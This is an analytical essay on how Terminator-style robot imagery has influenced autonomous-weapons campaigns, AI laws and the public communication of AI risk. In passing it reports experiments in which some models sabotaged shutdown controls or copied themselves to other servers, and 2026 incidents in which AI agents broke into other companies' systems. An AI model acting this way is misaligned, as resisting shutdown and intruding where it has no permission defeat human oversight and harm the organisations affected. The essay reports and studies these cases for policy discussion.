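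Other American politicians have used films to argue for action. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill before learning of the clause, told a hearing in June that she would not vote for the development of Skynet. Later that month Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* at a hearing on AI and China and warned about AI escaping human control.

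The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. Greene's comparison may have made the issue easier to explain, but it probably didn't decide the vote. Senators had also heard from state governors, child-safety groups and musicians who wanted to keep their states' protections. Almost all the laws at stake dealt with software, such as chatbots and faked videos. Greene could defend them by naming a film villain without suggesting that robots were the only danger.

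Comparing military AI to the Terminator can also be an argument for building it. In *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, Reynolds (2023) quotes Robert Work, then the second-highest civilian in the American defence department, asking how the United States should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators". Work was concerned that machines might make decisions faster than people, even if the decisions were bad. Listeners may conclude that America needs its own Terminators. Reynolds warns that such talk encourages the belief that faster military technology always makes a country safer.

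### Why the campaign kept the name

Once the charities had decided to campaign, they chose to use the name "killer robots", even though it had put them off. Marc Garlasco, an experienced disarmament campaigner, told Carpenter that science fiction would be "the elephant in the room" if they left it out. He thought it better to mention it and then move on to the real world. The charities used "killer robots" in press releases because ordinary people would understand it, but in reports for governments they wrote "fully autonomous weapons" and discussed the laws of war. The campaign's mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. Its coordinator, Mary Wareham, said the campaign had explained in its first press release that it wasn't talking about the Terminator.

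Carpenter (2016), in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, studied the campaign by interviewing leading campaigners in detail and observing its main events. Carpenter found that fiction made it easier for policy communities that were hostile to each other to talk. For example, a campaigner and a military lawyer who disagree about almost everything in a treaty may still have seen the same films. Fiction did not inspire the campaigners or supply their arguments, though commentators often assume it did.

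Interviews and observation are good for learning how people use a film in conversation, which a survey would probably miss. They are less reliable for learning what first made someone care about a subject. Campaigners who are trying to look serious have a reason to play down Hollywood's influence on them, and they may not know how large it was. Carpenter also could not compare the campaign with an identical one under a duller name. In her surveys, the name made almost no difference to how strongly Americans opposed the weapons, but a name can get a story into a newspaper without changing readers' opinions.

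The name "killer robots" attracted reporters. When the UN experts met in 2014, the *Wall Street Journal* announced Judgment Day for killer robots and printed a still from *RoboCop*, while Reuters used a picture from *The Terminator*. Delegates from 87 countries spoke at that meeting. The coverage plausibly helped bring some of them there, although governments also send diplomats to discuss weapons that no film has made famous.

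### Twelve years later

The campaign has won much attention but no treaty. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for negotiations on an agreement about autonomous weapons to begin by 2026. In September, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that this looked doubtful.

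At the member states' conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and at the end would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. On 21 November the conference agreed that a group of government experts should "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The states will decide later whether it should be legally binding.

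Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that armed drones that can strike targets independently have already been used in a few conflicts, though not widely. If the talks take the full two years, such weapons may become much more common before any rules exist.

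Most governments seem to want something stronger. The campaign Stop Killer Robots published its count under the title *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same 98 states more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

The United States preferred voluntary rules for autonomous weapons, and Russia said that existing humanitarian law already covered them. Neither of these main opponents argued that the weapons were science fiction. Both countries are also developing military AI, want few restrictions on it and can veto them. A famous name can put a subject on the agenda but can do little to prevent a veto. The accusation of hype that worried charities before 2013 had little to do with this outcome.

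### Reagan and WarGames

According to two well-known stories, a film changed an American president's policy. In both films, the threat is a machine without a human body.

Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David, the president's country retreat, on the weekend of its release in June 1983. In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer that nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Kaplan (2016) recounts in *WarGames and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* that a few days later Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether something like this could really happen. Vessey came back a week later and said that the problem was "much worse than you think". Kaplan writes that Reagan's question set off a series of memos and studies, which ended 15 months later when Reagan signed NSDD-145,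 a secret directive on computer security.

Three institutions repeat the story, but they all rely on Kaplan, so they don't independently confirm it. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls it one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, tells it in a summary of a talk by Kaplan. FindLaw, a legal website, says the film inspired America's first cybersecurity directive.

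Other sources support parts of the story. Lou Cannon's biography of Reagan, published in 1991, also describes him retelling the plot to members of Congress. The directive is now public, and its date, 17 September 1984, fits Kaplan's timing. The link between the question and the directive is harder to establish. A sequence of memos that begins with a president's question is good evidence that the question prompted officials to act, but it doesn't show that they would have done nothing without it.

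The Reagan administration had reasons besides *WarGames* to issue NSDD-145. The directive replaced one on protecting government communications that President Carter had issued in 1977. In the summer of 1983, the FBI caught the 414s, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and a cancer hospital in New York. When one of them testified to Congress that September, the committee also watched a clip from *WarGames*. According to FindLaw, a few scientists had worried about such break-ins since the earliest days of the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, and American spies were already exploiting similar weaknesses abroad.

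One of those scientists, Willis Ware, had helped with the film. Ware was a computer expert at RAND who had written about the security of shared computers in 1967. In the book *Dark Territory*, Kaplan says that the screenwriters asked Ware whether a teenager could really reach a military computer by telephone, and that Ware told them it was possible. The warning therefore reached the president through a film, after many years in which technical papers had brought it much less attention.

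*WarGames* probably made President Reagan ask a good question sooner than he otherwise would have. He wanted to know whether someone could break in, as the film's teenager does, and the directive was about spies and criminals getting into government systems. It did not deal with the film's other danger, a computer that can't tell a game from a war.

### Biden and the Entity

In 2023, Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is the Entity, an AI without a body. On 30 October that year, Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government.

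Fortune (2023) reported that the film "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. Its evidence was a remark by Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched the film with Biden. Reed said that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned" about AI, the film would have given him plenty more to worry about, which implies that Biden was concerned before he saw it.

*Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), the source of the interview with Reed, lists the film near the end of a long list of influences. Biden's cabinet had discussed AI at two meetings, and so had his science advisers. In June he had told a meeting of campaigners in San Francisco to take as long as they needed. He had also seen fake images of himself and his dog, and heard how a program could copy a voice from three seconds of speech. Boak and O'Brien connect these fakes with a specific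 policy, the labelling of content made by AI, but don't connect the film with any part of the order.

The dates make a large effect even less likely. The film opened in American cinemas on 12 July, and on 21 July the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced that the administration was already developing an executive order. Boak and O'Brien don't say when Biden saw the film, but unless he saw it on the one weekend between those dates, or at an early private screening, work on the order had already begun by then.

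Biden may still have pushed his staff harder after watching *Mission: Impossible Dead Reckoning Part One*. His October 2023 executive order on AI lists help with weapons and cyberattacks among the dangers of powerful models, along with the ability to escape human control through deception, which fits the film well. But AI researchers had been writing about deceptive systems for years, so the order's drafters did not need the film to think of that danger. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

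The Reagan story is much better evidence than the Biden story that a film can influence policy. However, people like to repeat stories of this kind. Reagan watched hundreds of films as president, and people don't write articles about the ones that didn't lead him to act. We therefore can't use these two cases to estimate how often films affect policy, but they contradict the idea that a film can alert a leader only to robots.

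### What the law counts as danger

If officials believed that dangerous AI must be a robot, their laws should reflect it. A European Parliament resolution from February 2017 comes close. It asked the European Commission to propose rules on robotics, and it began with Frankenstein's monster, the golem of Prague and Čapek's robots, and mentioned Asimov's laws. It suggested registering advanced robots and, in the long run, considering a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated. Its definition of a smart robot required at least some physical form, so a program on a server would not have qualified.

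The resolution included old stories in a policy document and used a definition that left out software. It had no legal force, however, and the law that eventually followed was very different. The EU's AI Act (2024) defines an AI system by how it works out its outputs, which may influence "physical or virtual environments". It bans some kinds of manipulation and social scoring, and has strict rules for systems that sort job applications, judge creditworthiness or help the police. It also covers robots, but mainly as one kind of product among many. It doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, including killer robots.

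American states have concentrated on the most powerful models. The laws use different terms for the worst outcomes:

| Law | Term | How much harm | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades control |
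| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Critical harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of damage | The model helps with such a weapon, or acts without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime for a person |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | A significant effect on the EU market, or on health, safety, security, rights or society; no fixed number | The abilities of the most powerful general-purpose models |
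| EU AI Act | Serious incident | A death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | An AI system causes it directly or indirectly |

None of these definitions requires a robot. The New York wording also covered a model that urged or helped someone else to commit the crime, as an AI without a body might do. New York later amended its act to follow California's more closely. The European definition of a serious incident includes indirect harm, so a patient's death could count if an AI system caused it by shutting down a hospital's computers.

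California's law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, whether or not they control a robot. It would not cover a humanoid robot that ran on a small model, even if the robot hurt someone, although other laws would still apply.

These laws have a gap that matters for AI without a body. In California, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody would have to qualify on other grounds, such as deceiving its developer to get around the controls. The gap comes from requiring an injury, not a robot, but it still makes an escape by software easier to overlook until somebody gets hurt.

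Lawmakers have therefore not neglected software to regulate robots, at least in these places. If anything, civilian software has new binding rules, while the talks on autonomous weapons have produced none. That comparison is a little unfair, because a state can pass a law with a simple majority, while the Geneva talks require consensus among all the countries involved. Existing laws of war also apply to weapons that choose their own targets.

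### Software in the military

The claim of neglect is more plausible for the armed forces. Reynolds argues that talk of Terminators may hide the ordinary ways AI will change war, such as sorting data and suggesting targets. His example is Palantir, which said Ukraine was using its software to help choose targets. Nadibaidze (2024), in *Visuals of AI in the military domain*, makes a similar complaint about pictures. When diplomats and campaigners met in Vienna in April 2024 to discuss regulating autonomous weapons, a cut-out of a metal robot stood at the entrance. Nadibaidze thinks such images suggest a distant war against conscious machines and distract from software that already helps officers make decisions.

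Both writers show that officials see and use the robot picture, but not that any official overlooked software because of it. Robert Work is an awkward example for Reynolds. Work had talked about Terminators, but in 2017 he set up Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for using AI to analyse drone footage, so the robot picture evidently didn't stop him from funding software. The Dutch government also hosted an international summit in 2023 on responsible military AI, a broader subject than autonomous weapons.

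The Geneva talks still have a gap because they deal only with autonomous weapons. A system like Lavender falls outside that category because officers approve the targets, even if they approve nearly everything it suggests. The gap follows from how the talks define autonomy, and a sensible lawyer might have chosen the same definition without any influence from robot films. Stop Killer Robots has noticed the gap too. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, spoke in November about AI "in the targeting cycle" as well as the weapons themselves.

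Ridicule delayed at least one campaign, and the robot picture has probably helped attract reporters to the same cause. The evidence that it has made governments neglect software is much weaker, and outside the armed forces most of it suggests the opposite. Researchers could test the claim about military software using countries' statements in Geneva since 2014, by checking whether delegations that mentioned robots or science fiction said less about targeting software than the others did.

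## Should people who explain AI risk use or avoid the Terminator?

People who explain the risks of AI have the same problem as the campaigners against killer robots. If they mention *The Terminator*, some listeners will laugh, and if they don't, somebody will probably bring it up anyway. The film's metal skeleton roughly matched the campaigners' subject, because an autonomous weapon has a body, but it doesn't fit an article about software that breaks into computers.

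### The case for avoiding it

The computer scientist Stuart Russell refuses to give interviews until the journalist promises not to "put a Terminator on it". Danny Fortson, who interviewed him, found this a little ironic because Russell had made *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film in which palm-sized drones carrying explosives hunt down student protesters and politicians. But the film was a warning about armed drones, so its frightening images showed the machines it was warning about.

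In The Conversation's *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines*, Stuart Armstrong compares people with chimpanzees to explain why it matters that the Terminator isn't extremely intelligent. The human brain is not much bigger than a chimpanzee's, yet there are billions of people and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, whose survival now depends on what people decide.

An AI that was only software could copy itself, train each copy in a different skill and link the copies. Armstrong imagines a committee with the talents of Einstein, Napoleon and Thomas Edison. Such a committee might act as everyone's personal assistant and manipulate people one at a time. Someone who expects a dangerous AI to look like Arnold Schwarzenegger could overlook these dangers.

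Kelsey Piper said in 2021 that films about robots with guns had damaged work on AI risk. She suggested the cigarette company Philip Morris as a better comparison. That comparison directs attention to the people who sell a dangerous product rather than to robots.

The evidence that the comparison does damage is mixed. The charities that first refused to campaign against autonomous weapons did so because of the hype, which supports Piper's view. But when Rethink Priorities asked Americans why they rejected the risk of extinction from AI, few called it science fiction. Engineers and officials may be more easily put off than the general public, because an association with a silly film could harm their reputations. If so, the comparison might do quite a lot of harm in a ministry while doing little on television.

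Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun want people to stop worrying about the Terminator for a different reason: they don't expect an AI to try to take over. In Scientific American, they use other animals to support their view that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to rule. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear ranking, and orangutans mostly live alone. Male elephants do fight for dominance, but over mates. If people had descended from elephants, they might have associated intelligence with cooperation.

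The elephants are a good counterexample to the claim that every clever being wants power, but they don't address Armstrong's argument, in which the dangerous AI is a spam filter. A powerful enough filter might cut spam by killing the spammers or shutting down the internet, without wanting to dominate anybody. It would also have a reason to behave well while it was weak, because people would switch it off if it revealed such a plan.

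Zador and LeCun believe that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set, and they mention Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm. But setting the goal is the hard part. In his defence of the Terminator, Matthew Yglesias quotes a warning that an AI that strictly obeyed Asimov's law would have to keep interfering in people's lives to prevent even the slightest injury. Zador and LeCun's argument about evolution doesn't establish their conclusion that even armies of superintelligent robots fighting a third world war would remain under human command.

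### The case for using it

The pseudonymous writer skluug thinks people who work on AI risk should stop denying that it resembles *The Terminator*. The case for worrying is that people may build an AI more powerful than themselves, and that it may not share their goals. The film has the same premise, which is why its story is plausible enough to film. If an expert insists that the danger is nothing like the film and then describes machines wiping out humanity, listeners may wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the expert is hiding something.

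This argument is persuasive when the listener has already brought up the film. A flat "no" would confuse a reasonable person and make them feel stupid for asking. skluug went further and called it dishonest to reject the comparison just to avoid looking silly, but later admitted that this was too idealistic. Whether one thing is "like" another is a matter of judgement, and a busy official may give the speaker only a minute to make the case.

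skluug also hopes that films could win support for work on AI risk, as they may have done for asteroids. The philosopher Toby Ord has described how people watched a comet hit Jupiter, and how the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* then made a splash at about the time that efforts to track asteroids won political support. Ord was not optimistic about repeating this success with other dangers. In Ord's account, a real collision also came before the films, so they had a recent event to remind people of. When skluug was writing, AI had no equivalent.

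Yglesias argues more practically in Slow Boring that many more people have seen a Terminator film than will ever read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on AI risk, which Yglesias admits to having skimmed. He also likes what the third film implies about politics. Sarah Connor tries to prevent the disaster by destroying the research that leads to Skynet, but she only delays it because rival armed forces all want such systems. Viewers can learn that blowing up one laboratory wouldn't solve the problem.

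Yglesias also makes a weaker argument, that worried researchers should embrace the Terminator films because the films annoy complacent researchers. He quotes a BBC article that compares the films with *Jaws*, which gave people a misleading idea of sharks, and in which a Facebook researcher says of an uncontrollable AI that it is "not going to happen". But a film can annoy both groups for good reasons. It could frighten some people about androids while convincing others that the whole subject is silly, and neither reaction would help anyone understand a dangerous program.

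### How well does the film fit?

The most damaging objection, which commenters raised with skluug, is that the Terminator comparison places the danger in androids and suggests that people could win by shooting them. Skynet is software when it starts the war, but the films spend most of their time on people fighting robots. In a follow-up, skluug conceded that the biggest hole in the original post was its failure to discuss the misleading prominence of killer robots, but was not very worried about it. One commenter had found that people easily separate the robots and the time travel from the main idea, especially if someone points out the difference immediately.

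Yglesias imagines a safety researcher at a party who agrees that the work is about something like the Terminator, then adds that nobody is worried about androids with shotguns. The worry is about a system like Skynet, which people build to defend a country and which decides that humanity is the threat. This one-sentence correction might not be enough, since the listener has probably spent two hours watching the android and will hear about Skynet for only ten seconds.

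The *Terminator* films handle the AI's motive better than their critics admit. skluug suggests that those who complain about robots hating humanity may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which an AI gives a speech comparing people to a plague. Yglesias notes that the first two *Terminator* films give Skynet different reasons to attack. In the first, it seems to have been told to eliminate threats and applied this to everyone. In the second, its operators try to switch it off, so they really are a threat to it. Engineers would therefore have two different mistakes to prevent, a badly specified goal and a system that protects itself so that it can keep running.

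Recent experiments make the second motive look less far-fetched. According to VICE's *Terminator Got the AI Takeover Wrong*, Palisade Research and other safety groups found that some advanced models sabotaged the controls for shutting them down or copied themselves to other servers. Palisade's researchers called this a survival drive, meaning that a model tries to keep running to finish its task. A model that resists being switched off in a test may not do so in ordinary use. But these models acted to keep themselves running even though they did not evolve among primates, so the results count against Zador and LeCun's claim that an AI has no reason to protect itself.

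Experts disagree about whether AI would become dangerous as quickly as it does in *Terminator 2*, where Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and becomes self-aware 25 days later. skluug considers this a fairly faithful picture of the sudden takeover that Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky have warned about, in which one system quickly becomes capable enough to endanger everyone. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a slower failure, in which people come to rely on many AI systems that seek influence, until something goes wrong and the systems can no longer be corrected.

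The journalist Dylan Matthews used Christiano's account to argue that an AI disaster would be creepier than the Terminator. Matthews took "influence" to mean persuading people, but Christiano replied that it also included controlling the military. A slow disaster might therefore begin undramatically and still end much like a Terminator film. The incidents of 2026 fit the slower account better in one way, because people found out about AI agents breaking into computers before any catastrophe happened, a warning that the characters in the films don't get.

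The Terminator films show a roughly fair war between people and machines, and skluug points out that there would be no story if humans didn't stand a chance. Since Skynet never does anything especially clever, such as inventing a weapon that people can't understand, skluug thinks "worse than Terminator" would be a better description of a superintelligent AI. That may be too pessimistic about the early stages. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations would be vulnerable to workers who refused to turn up, and engineers could look for its copies and disconnect them. The films are probably more wrong about how people would resist than about whether they could.

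The Terminator comparison is reasonably good on motive, debatable on speed and the chances of resistance, and poor on the need for a robot body. If someone asks whether AI risk is like the Terminator, the fairest short answer may be that it is like Skynet before it had any robots. This answer accepts what the listener already knows and corrects the part most likely to mislead them, but it doesn't justify illustrating articles with images of the Terminator.

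### Replacing the robot

The AI Myths project advises against illustrating an article with a humanoid robot unless the article is explicitly about humanoid robots. It separates good robots used in the wrong place, such as R2-D2 from *Star Wars* above an article about small businesses, from pictures that are bad anywhere. The bad pictures include robots with breasts, robots wearing headphones in a call centre, and a robot using a stethoscope when it would surely have a built-in sensor.

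The project considers the misplaced pictures harmless in themselves and often funny, but it is more troubled by what the bad ones imply about race and sex. It cites the anthropologist Beth Singler, who collected 79 versions of a popular image in which a human hand reaches towards a robot's. The human hand was white in all 79 and male in 78. For this reason, replacing the robot pictures would be worthwhile even if they had no effect on what people fear.

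Better Images of AI (2023), a non-profit collaboration, offers alternatives to pictures of sentient robots, which it says can suggest "the presence of robots where there are none". The BBC's research department provided some of the images, and at least some carry a licence that lets anyone reuse them with a credit. Dihal and Duarte (2023) wrote the collaboration's guide, *Better Images of AI*, for people who choose or make pictures. Wageningen University's *How to depict artificial intelligence?* gives researchers the collaboration's advice, including a list of clichés to avoid, such as white robots, falling computer code and computerised brains.

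Advice about pictures of AI may not reach the people who choose them. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, an Oxford researcher said that pictures of AI had stayed much the same while the technology changed, and that MIT's AI laboratories already had similar graphics in the late 1990s. The researcher also said that newsrooms handle pictures in a separate department from the reporting. A journalist could therefore read the whole guide and write a careful article about a chatbot, and the article could still be published with a picture of a white robot.

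Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to stop presenting AI as human-like. It recommends plain descriptions of what AI systems do, because human-like language can shift responsibility away from the developers and institutions behind them. But its accompanying photograph shows Pepper, a humanoid robot, meeting an elderly woman.

Nobody appears to have measured whether either project changed what newspapers print or what readers believe. The share of robots in German newspaper pictures fell between 2019 and 2023, but the researchers who counted them thought ChatGPT was probably the reason. Universities have taken some notice of the projects. Wageningen recommends the guide, and the British research project XR Stories used a picture from the library for an article by the researcher Jenn Chubb on its website.

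*Expert views about missing AI narratives* calls for new stories as well as new pictures. Chubb and two colleagues interviewed experts, one of whom spoke of a "story crisis". In the dominant stories, AI either solves every political problem or arrives as a robot that takes people's jobs. Chubb gives the example of Ai-Da, a humanoid robot artist that appeared before the House of Lords in October 2022 and was said to have fallen asleep when it powered down. Experts told Chubb that people ought to hear from roboticists rather than robots.

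Chubb wants stories that are realistic, nuanced and inclusive, and asks writers to consider who is telling the story, in what genre and for what purpose. But as one of the experts said, "no-one likes a boring story". Yglesias would rather have more exciting films on the subject, and suggests adapting Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel* so that journalists could explain why its laws of robotics wouldn't work. It might be a good film, but it could still encourage viewers to picture AI as a robot, because the detective's partner in the novel is a robot who looks human.

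### When a correction reassures people

Correcting a mistaken picture of AI can make people less worried, including about real dangers. When the FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies communication about social issues, tested its definitions of AI, some participants began by arguing that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. The statement that AI has no consciousness seemed to reassure them.

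The institute regards this as a success. It wants people to pay attention to biased systems in policing, health insurance and child welfare, and thinks that fears of a takeover distract from these. FrameWorks Institute (2021) had already partly blamed science-fiction talk of robots taking over for people's difficulty in understanding AI. But a program doesn't need to be conscious to pursue a harmful goal, so somebody who was afraid of a conscious machine and now fears no machine at all is still mistaken about the risk.

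If a communicator says only that AI isn't a robot, people who think the robot is the dangerous part may relax. It would be safer to explain at the same time what software can do, such as shutting down a hospital's computers.

FrameWorks didn't test this. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) lists the nine statements that 250 people in the pilot survey rated before and after reading a definition. They include claims that AI can think like a human, that it can develop a consciousness and that its results are always accurate, but none mentions robots or bodies. The finding that people felt reassured came from interviews and small group discussions, which can reveal how people reason but not how many would react the same way.

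### Testing the messages

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce the risk of human extinction, tested whether news articles and videos about the danger from AI change people's minds. According to *Paper Summary*, the observatory's Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century and listed the most likely causes of extinction, then read or watched one article or video and answered again.

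The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. About 40% of participants also moved AI up their list of causes or added it for the first time, though this share ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the item. Videos raised the estimates by an average of 4.8 percentage points more than articles did.

The design probably exaggerates the effect, because it had no comparison group that read about something else, and people who answer the same question just before and after a warning can easily guess what the researcher hopes to see. With only 50 people per survey, chance alone could move each share by about 13 points, so the ranking of individual items isn't very reliable. Georgiadis didn't check how long the effect lasted. A commenter warned that people on Prolific, the website that supplied the participants, tend to be more liberal and better educated than the general public.

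The observatory has also tracked how many Americans are aware of the danger. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey, which had 300 participants. Its writer calls the method rough and puts little weight on the exact number. The rise is large enough to be real, but the surveys don't show what caused it, and millions of people began using chatbots during the same period.

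The Seismic Foundation wants the public to demand regulation of AI, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician, and tested which messages would best persuade people to do so. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each question, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling.

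Everyone answered 15 such questions, so each message appeared about

1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3,500 times.

That is plenty for a reliable ranking. Jobs ranked first, and children also ranked high. Existential risk ranked last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth out of six. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these explanations apply to AI.

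People in the survey could only compare the 18 messages with one another, so one theme would have scored lowest even if every message had moved them to action. Three messages also can't represent every way of explaining existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues think Hollywood spectacle has made the danger seem to belong with supervillains, but the survey didn't compare a message that mentioned the Terminator with one that didn't. It also didn't test pictures, though they suggest doing so in future research.

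The Seismic and observatory results are compatible, because a person can raise their estimate of the risk of extinction after watching a video and still be more likely to sign a petition about jobs. Campaigners who want new laws may therefore care more about Seismic's test, while those who want people to understand the danger need a test closer to the observatory's.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) offers some reassurance to critics who worry that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The two University of Zurich researchers showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more anyway. According to Neuroscience News, the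 three experiments had 10,800 participants, far more than the other tests. However, reading a headline is only a brief exposure, and newspapers that print hundreds of articles about extinction have less room for other subjects.

None of these researchers told people that AI needs no body to do harm and then checked whether they believed it. Some of the observatory's articles and videos may well have explained this, but the observatory mainly measured how likely people thought extinction was and where they ranked AI among the possible causes. Someone whose estimate rose from 10% to 20% might still have believed that dangerous AI must be a robot.

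### After the break-ins of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face gave communicators a real example of AI without a body doing something dangerous, and at least one firm, Engagious, tested it almost immediately. In its dial tests, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds in July and August with groups of conservative and liberal men and women.

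In the first round, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the break-in. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. The danger had sounded like scaremongering in the first round, but now it seemed plausible.

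The second script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction and Hollywood. In response, participants mentioned *The Terminator*; *I, Robot*; *2001: A Space Odyssey*; *Mission: Impossible*; episodes of *Star Trek*; and *Maximum Overdrive*, a 1986 film in which lorries and other machines attack people. They thought of software characters, HAL and the Entity, as well as robots, which suggests that a story about software can remind people of films about software. Engagious doesn't report how many people mentioned each film.

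This is the closest anyone has come to testing skluug's advice to admit that the danger sounds crazy and then insist that it is real. But Engagious changed several parts of the script at once, so the Hugging Face story alone may explain the result, and the mention of Hollywood may have had no effect. The summary also gives no group sizes. In both rounds, people supported the proposed safety rules, such as requiring companies to report incidents and keep a way to switch off their AI. In the first round, they did so whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so communicators may not need to convince people of the extinction risk to gain their support for regulation.

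The order of events is similar to the one Ord describes for asteroids. People take a film more seriously when something real has just happened, and the event can also correct the impression the film gives. Listeners who learn that a program broke into a company's servers know of a danger that plainly wasn't an android.

*Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit the FrameWorks Institute published in August, advises communicators not to present AI as an unstoppable force or as having intentions of its own. It also advises them to keep the people who design and use AI in view. Its sample message includes the claim that AI "is not an independent force". That claim is harder to defend after a model broke into another company without being told to, even though people built the model and ran the test.

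Communicators can still follow the useful part of this advice by naming OpenAI as the company responsible for the model and describing the break-in without mentioning hatred, consciousness or a robot.
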